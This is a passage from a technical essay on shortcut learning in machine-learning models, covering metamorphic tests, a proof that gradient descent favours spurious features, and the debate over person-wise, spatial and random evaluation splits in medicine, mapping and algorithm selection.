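All three selectors still beat the single best after stretching. The two-point advantage of ranks is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.6 points. Augmentation brought all three selectors to 64% or 65% on the stretched instances, but lowered the scores of the two that used heights by about two points on the original instances.

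A selector only has to rank the right optimiser first, so it can choose correctly despite errors that would make R² very low. Some of the six optimisers also use the heights themselves, so part of the ten-point fall may come from changes in the correct answers rather than from a shortcut.

### What the test can miss

A model can pass the Rubber Ruler Test without having learned anything about landscapes. Petelin and Cenikj's model, whose only input was the function's name, would make the same predictions before and after the stretching, so its score would not change for optimisers that use only the order of heights. The rank-based network's steady 0.66 could likewise come from recognising functions by the order of their heights.

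The results on unfamiliar functions make this a real possibility. When Tanaka and colleagues held out whole functions, the median R² was negative in every condition, including those that used ranks or augmentation. The rank-based network that had scored 0.66 fell to −0.70.

The main result, based on one pair of optimisers and one benchmark, is presented as proof that such shortcuts can occur. The drop itself looks solid, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 1.09 after allowing for a different choice of 24 functions. But the same calculation could not establish that the network with all 59 features would still do worse than the one with only the invariant features.

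### Why learn a shortcut when the core features are enough?

The simplest reason a model learns a shortcut is that it improves the fit to the training data. The heights gave the network information about the training labels that the 36 invariant features lacked. A learning algorithm that reduces training error will tend to use such information, whether it builds decision trees or a neural network.

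Neural networks can also rely on a cue they don't need. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small example in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each instance is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third value equals the label in all but a small share λ of the instances, and the other values are noise.

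The first two values together determine the label perfectly, but neither is useful without the other. The third value is slightly less accurate but predicts the label on its own. Under the strict definition used so far, it isn't a shortcut feature, because it adds nothing to a predictor that has the first two.

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on a small batch of instances. Early in training, the weight on the third value grows at each step by an amount proportional to its current size plus a constant. The weights that detect the XOR pattern grow in a similar way, but their constant is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of values. With 10,000 values, their constant is about 100 times smaller, and because growth is exponential, the third value soon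 dominates.

The network then has little left to learn from. The influence of an instance on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ, the margin, is large when the network is confidently right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose that the margin is 4 for instances that fit the shortcut and −4 for the exceptions, and that one instance in 1,000 is an exception:

| Instances | Influence of each | Share of instances | Total influence |
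|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the shortcut | 0.018 | 99.9% | 0.018 |
| Exceptions | 0.982 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Each exception has about 55 times the influence of an ordinary instance, but there are too few exceptions to reverse the shortcut's growth. The instances that could have taught the network the XOR rule now barely affect it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if exceptions become rare enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the instances that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This holds even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the third value. A random held-out test would have the same tiny share of exceptions, so the network's score on it would approach 100%.

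More exceptions help. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron that has already learned the shortcut, the weight on the XOR pattern grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This gives 0.09 when 1% of instances are exceptions and 0.40 when 10% are, so learning is about four times as fast at 10%. In simulations with enough exceptions, networks eventually learned XOR, though some neurons kept using the third value. Stretched training copies may help similarly, by providing instances in which the usual link between heights and answers breaks.

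The proof covers only two-layer networks, values of +1 or −1, and a single shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different approach. It distinguishes a feature's predictability (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how closely it matches the patterns that a network learns fastest). The shortcut features it examined were less predictive but more available than the core features. The shortcut features could still dominate when the researchers controlled the margin, so a tendency towards large margins can't be the only cause.

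### Where the shortcut sits in a deep network

Larger networks may still contain core information that they fail to use. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a handwritten digit into the corner of photographs of ten kinds of object. The digit nearly always matched the kind of object in the skewed training data but was random in the clean data.

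Training on the skewed data raised VGG-11's error rate on photographs with random digits from 7.2% to 52.4%. The error rate of ConvNeXt-T, a more modern network, rose from 1.9% to 11.6%.

To find out which layers were responsible for the added error, the researchers divided each of four networks into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean photographs and the others on skewed ones. When only the final block learned from clean photographs, 76% to 81% of the added error disappeared. The earlier blocks had evidently kept much of the information needed to recognise the objects, even though they had learned from skewed photographs. Almost none of the added error appeared when only the final block learned from skewed photographs. The final block could rely heavily on the digit only if earlier blocks had learned to make it prominent.

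Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut and later layers mostly lose the core features. No single block caused the whole effect, and the blocks' individual contributions did not add up to the total. Where a network encoded the shortcut also depended on the cue. Networks encoded the digit earlier than they encoded gender as a cue to hair colour in celebrity photographs.

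These results suggest that retraining the last layer on balanced data could repair much of the damage. But the networks were pre-trained on a large image collection, so they probably had useful features before training on the digits. In the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse, the network never learns the XOR pattern, so a new last layer has nothing to use.

### Finding a change that preserves the answer

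The test is valid only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. In mathematics, this can be nearly certain. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes 4,204 variants of 1,051 advanced problems that differ from the originals only in their variable names. Some of the new names are deliberately misleading, such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number. A program rejects any new name that the problem already uses, so two quantities can't share a name.

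Rewording ordinary language is riskier because the rewrite can change the meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models. In one test, GPT-4 changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" when the researchers paraphrased the input, so at least one answer had to be wrong. On average, the models failed 18% of the tests. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Many of the others reflected limits of the method, such as rewrites that had changed the meaning.

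Careful screening can reduce such false alarms. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests email assistants with reworded requests. Software first confirms that each new version keeps every number and protected phrase, and a language model then judges whether it asks for exactly the same information. Another check rejects versions that don't read like something a person would type.

Even a valid rewrite can make a task harder. *RePro* (2026) rewrites maths problems and verifies the new versions with proofs. It examines whether changes in length, numbers or solution complexity could explain why accuracy falls, and it treats the falls as sensitivity to rewriting, not as proof that a model had memorised the originals.

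Sometimes a tester knows only the direction in which a prediction should change. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the example of adding ten years to a patient's age, which should not lower the predicted risk by more than a small tolerance. A violation reveals a fault, but a model can satisfy the rule and still rely on a shortcut. The rule may also be wrong. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening such rules before using them, because a change that is easy to compute may make no physical sense.

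For some shortcuts, nobody knows of a change that would expose them. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the left and right markers on chest X-rays because the markers are not signs of COVID-19. But Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of an image, and there is no known way to remove them all without altering any sign of disease.

Routers that choose among language models present a different difficulty, because rewording a query may change which model answers it best even if the correct answer stays the same. A router that switches models after the rewording could therefore be right to do so. To find out, the auditor would have to run every candidate model on the reworded query, as Tanaka and colleagues reran every optimiser on the stretched functions.

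## Which split should an evaluation use?

Instance-wise and group-wise splits of the same data can give very different scores, and researchers disagree about which to believe. Much of the debate has been in medicine, where the groups are usually people, and in mapping, where they are places.

### The case for copying the intended use

Saeb and colleagues argue that test data should relate to the training data in the same way future cases will. If a tool will diagnose new patients, researchers should test it on people who are not in its training data. If it will forecast the course of a known patient's illness, it may train on that patient's earlier records, but the test records should come later, because a random split would let it train on records from after the ones it has to predict. If the tool will be used at a new clinic, researchers should hold out whole clinics.

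Their simulation shows when the choice of split matters. Each simulated person had ten features, and every recorded value was a sum:

value = a × disease + b × person + c × record + constant

Disease is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person term is a random number that stays the same in all of one person's records, while the record term changes from record to record. Saeb and colleagues fixed the disease weight a at 0.5 and varied the person weight b and the record weight c between 0 and 2. When b is 2, a random healthy person's average on a single feature is higher than a random patient's 36% of the time. The feature is then a weak sign of the disease but a good way to recognise people, at least if c is small. This explains why, with few people, raising b sharply increased the group-wise error but left the instance-wise error low.

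Splitting by record rather than by person also gave a much lower error on their smartphone recordings of everyday activities. To see how common this split was, they reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 split the data by record, although the models in all 62 were meant for use across people. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% in those that split by record and 13% in those that split by person. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two kinds of paper about equally often.

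### Little's objections

In an exchange about the paper published by Little and colleagues, Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, argued that splitting by person can also mislead. In his statistical argument, he assumes that each record is drawn independently, by picking one of the people at random and then one of that person's possible records. Such records are i.i.d., even though each person's values cluster together. A random split keeps them i.i.d., but a split by person does not, because the people in the test data have different distributions of values from the people in the training data.

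Little supported this with speech recordings from a study of Parkinson's disease. Each person's values for the feature Little examined differed significantly from everyone else's, but successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was 0.06). Little took this low correlation as evidence that the recordings were independent of each other.

The argument works for new recordings of the same people, but not for a clinic that screens strangers. If each record were a random draw from a large population, hardly any two would come from the same person, and the two splits would be almost identical. The low correlation Little found between successive recordings within one person also doesn't show that records are independent across the population. Suppose that differences between people account for 80% of the variance, and each person's recordings vary independently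 around that person's average. Successive recordings within one person are then uncorrelated, but across the population two recordings of the same person have a correlation of 0.8. The mismatch between a held-out person and everyone else would also occur with a real new patient.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, said the choice depends on which error the researcher wants to estimate. For new patients, that is the average error over people drawn from the population, so the researcher has to keep all records from the test patients out of the training data. For known patients, it is the error given who the person is, so the training data should include some of their records.

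Little also suggested that group-wise scores might be too low because of underfitting. Removing a person from the training data can remove part of the pattern the model needs to learn. This effect appeared in the activity data, where group-wise error fell from about 9% when the model trained on half of the 30 people to 7% when it trained on 29. A researcher who holds out half of the people will therefore underestimate the accuracy of a final model trained on all of them.

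Underfitting can't explain the whole gap, though. When Saeb and colleagues tested their simulated classifiers on additional people, the group-wise estimate was much closer to the true error. Later permutation tests avoid comparing splits. Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled diagnoses between people, and classifiers still scored well above chance on these arbitrary labels under an instance-wise split, which recognising people can explain but underfitting can't. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports a similar result.

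These tests don't answer Little's other objection, that a group-wise split can leave a different confound in place. For example, splitting by person will not reveal that a model detects age instead of the disease. Little worried that researchers would trust such a result only because it came from the recommended split. Little advised trying both splits, treating an unexpected difference as a possible sign that the model recognises people, and then fixing the cause.

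Saeb's team agreed that splitting by person is not strict enough. A developer who adjusts a model after seeing its test score passes information about the test people into the model, even if none of their records are in the training data. The team recommends setting aside a large test set at the start or running a preregistered replication.

### The same dispute about maps

People who make environmental maps have a similar problem, because nearby places tend to be alike. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in central Africa and averaged the measurements over one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images and data on climate, terrain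 and soil.

With a random split, R² was 0.53. They define R² as a squared correlation, so it cannot be negative. When they held out whole clusters of squares up to 150 km across, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, only slightly below the 82 from always predicting the average. In another test, they removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

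They also trained a model on only each square's coordinates, the mapping equivalent of a group-only baseline. It did about as well as the full model at every distance. The climate and satellite features could locate a square to within about 25 km, so the full model had probably learned where each square was and used the biomass of its neighbours. Ploton and colleagues found a similar result for a published world map of nematode worms, where the original R² was 0.86 and coordinates alone gave 0.80.

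Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over the whole mapped area, including places close to the training data. A test that uses only places far from the training data leaves out the places that are easiest to predict. They recommend choosing new test locations by probability sampling, in which every location has a known, positive chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, however similar neighbouring places are.

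To demonstrate this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 training locations, trained a model and compared its estimated error with its actual error over the whole map. When the training locations were spread across the area, ordinary random cross-validation was nearly unbiased. When the locations were clustered, it underestimated the error. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in every case. The size of these biases might differ with field measurements, because the "true" map was partly derived from satellite data, and the model's features also included satellite data.

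Both methods can misestimate a map's error. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 1 on the 80% of a map that lies near clusters of training plots, and 4 on the 20% that lies far away. The map's true error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. A random split gives an estimate of 1 because it tests the model only near other plots, while a split that holds out distant clusters gives 4.

This suggests that Ploton and colleagues' score on the random split was too high for a map of the whole region, because their plots were in dense clusters with large gaps between them. Their score of 0.14 could still be too low for that map. Wadoux and colleagues say that Ploton's team did not evaluate how strongly the features relate to biomass, but the comparison with coordinates provides evidence about this. A map can be accurate near its training plots even if the model has learned nothing that would help in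 another forest.

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) offer a compromise that needs no new measurements. They measure how far each location on the map is from the nearest training point, then divide the data so that the distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. If the training points cover the area evenly, the split is close to random; if they are clustered, it leaves larger gaps between test and training points.

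Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated Wadoux and colleagues' simulation with four arrangements of training points. The matched split gave reliable estimates in three of them. In the fourth, where the model had to predict biomass in a separate region, every form of cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy. Matching distances can't reproduce conditions that are missing from the training data, so they advise limiting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places that resemble the training data.

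### What can go wrong with a group-wise split

A group-wise split can give a very imprecise estimate of accuracy when there are few groups. Suppose a test has 20 people with 100 recordings each, and a classifier gets either all of a person's recordings right or all of them wrong. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 recordings as independent would understate it as 1 point.

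*S2 Heart Sound Detects Aortic Valve Calcification Independent of Hemodynamic Changes* describes a classifier trained to detect diseased heart valves in mice from heart sounds. The researchers tried every possible way of dividing the mice and found that accuracy depended on which mice were in the training data. Varoquaux recommends holding out 10% to 20% of the data at a time and repeating the test with different divisions. Repeating the test reduces the effect of a lucky division, but it doesn't add new mice or people to the data.

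Held-out groups can also share a shortcut with the training groups. Zech and colleagues kept patients apart in their pneumonia study, but the test X-rays came from the same hospitals as the training ones, so the network could still benefit from recognising the hospital. A researcher can hold out whole hospitals too, or choose test data in which the suspected shortcut doesn't predict the answer. Varoquaux gives an example from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so a model could estimate age from signs of movement. Researchers checked for this by testing their model on a subset of people whose age and movement were uncorrelated.

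If a test set reverses the link between the shortcut and the answer, a developer who knows about the reversal can exploit it. Suppose a benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about photographs, and the answer is "yes" to 80% of them in the training data but "no" to 80% in the test data. A model that always answers "yes" scores 20%, while one that always gives the rarer training answer scores 80% without using the photographs. Teney and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 about VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images. Leave-one-out cross-validation had accidentally created a similar reversal, which the rule that diagnosed whichever condition was rarer in the training data exploited. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, both models would score 50%.

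### New functions in algorithm selection

When Petelin and Cenikj held out whole BBOB functions, standard landscape features did no better than the mean ranks, but 24 functions may have been too few to learn from. In *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization* (2025), Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues tested selectors on 8,280 functions, each a mixture of two BBOB functions. They made five copies of each mixture and compared four splits. The optimisers were five versions of differential evolution (DE) and five of particle swarm optimisation (PSO).

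A selector's score ranges from 0, for always choosing the worst optimiser, to 1, for always choosing the best. The table shows how much the standard features improved the median score over a baseline that used only the optimisers' average performance in training.

| Split | All ten optimisers | Best two of each type | Five DE | Five PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New copies of the training mixtures | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
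| Random | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| New mixtures with one familiar parent function | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| New mixtures with no familiar parent function | −0.011 | −0.009 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

The random split was nearly as easy as testing on new copies. The gain shrank when only one parent function had appeared in training, and essentially disappeared when neither had. This also limits what we can conclude from Dietrich and colleagues' results, because their test mixtures used the same 24 parent functions as their training mixtures.

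Newer features, including several learned by neural networks, did not solve the problem. Cenikj and colleagues found that two functions tended to suit the same optimisers only when their features were almost identical. A selector could therefore do well on a near-copy of a training function and still fail on a new kind of function. The benchmark may be part of the cause, since Cenikj and colleagues suggest that its easiest split is almost trivial and its hardest extremely difficult.

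Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, went on to test selectors on practical problems. They used BBOB, a second set of artificial functions called CEC, and two collections of practical tasks in planning robot movements and drone paths. They trained each selector on one collection to choose among eight optimisers, then tested it on all four.

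Selectors beat the baseline only inconsistently on a new collection. The largest improvement was about 0.8, for selectors trained on CEC and tested on six-dimensional drone problems. Since scores can't exceed 1, the baseline scored at most about 0.2, so the optimiser with the best average on CEC was a very poor choice for drones. Using a single better optimiser for every drone problem could have produced much of this gain. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the selectors could tell drone problems apart, even though the collection contains hundreds of them.

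In many other cases, the selectors had learned to make the same choice almost every time. On six-dimensional problems, those trained on BBOB chose one optimiser 90% of the time, and those trained on drone problems chose a different one 96% of the time. This leaves little room to improve on the single best optimiser.

When the researchers combined all four collections for training and testing, the selectors beat the baseline. They conclude that training on varied sources helps selectors generalise to practical problems. That may be true, but the training and test problems came from the same four sources, so a selector could have improved its score by recognising the source. Training on three collections and testing on the fourth would test the claim better.

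### Choosing the split

The test should hold out the unit that will be new when the predictor is used, such as a recording, a person, a hospital or a type of function.

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Monitoring known patients | Each patient's later records |
| Screening new patients at the same hospital | Whole patients |
| Moving to other hospitals | Whole hospitals |
| Mapping the area around existing plots | A probability sample of the area, or plots at matching distances |
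| Choosing optimisers for variants of familiar functions | New variants |
| Choosing optimisers for unfamiliar problems | Whole functions, or whole collections of them |
| Routing a company's usual queries among language models | Later queries from the same source |
| Routing new kinds of query | Whole domains |

Many tools will be used on both familiar and unfamiliar groups, so researchers should report a score for each. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 95% of known patients and 75% of new ones. If 70% of a clinic's patients are known, the tool's overall accuracy there is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%. At a clinic where only 30% are known, it is 81%. Each clinic can work out its own figure from the two scores, but not from the 89% alone.

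Sometimes the data contain only one example of the unit that will be new. If all the X-rays come from one hospital, no split can measure accuracy at another. The researcher then has to collect data elsewhere or limit the claim to that hospital.
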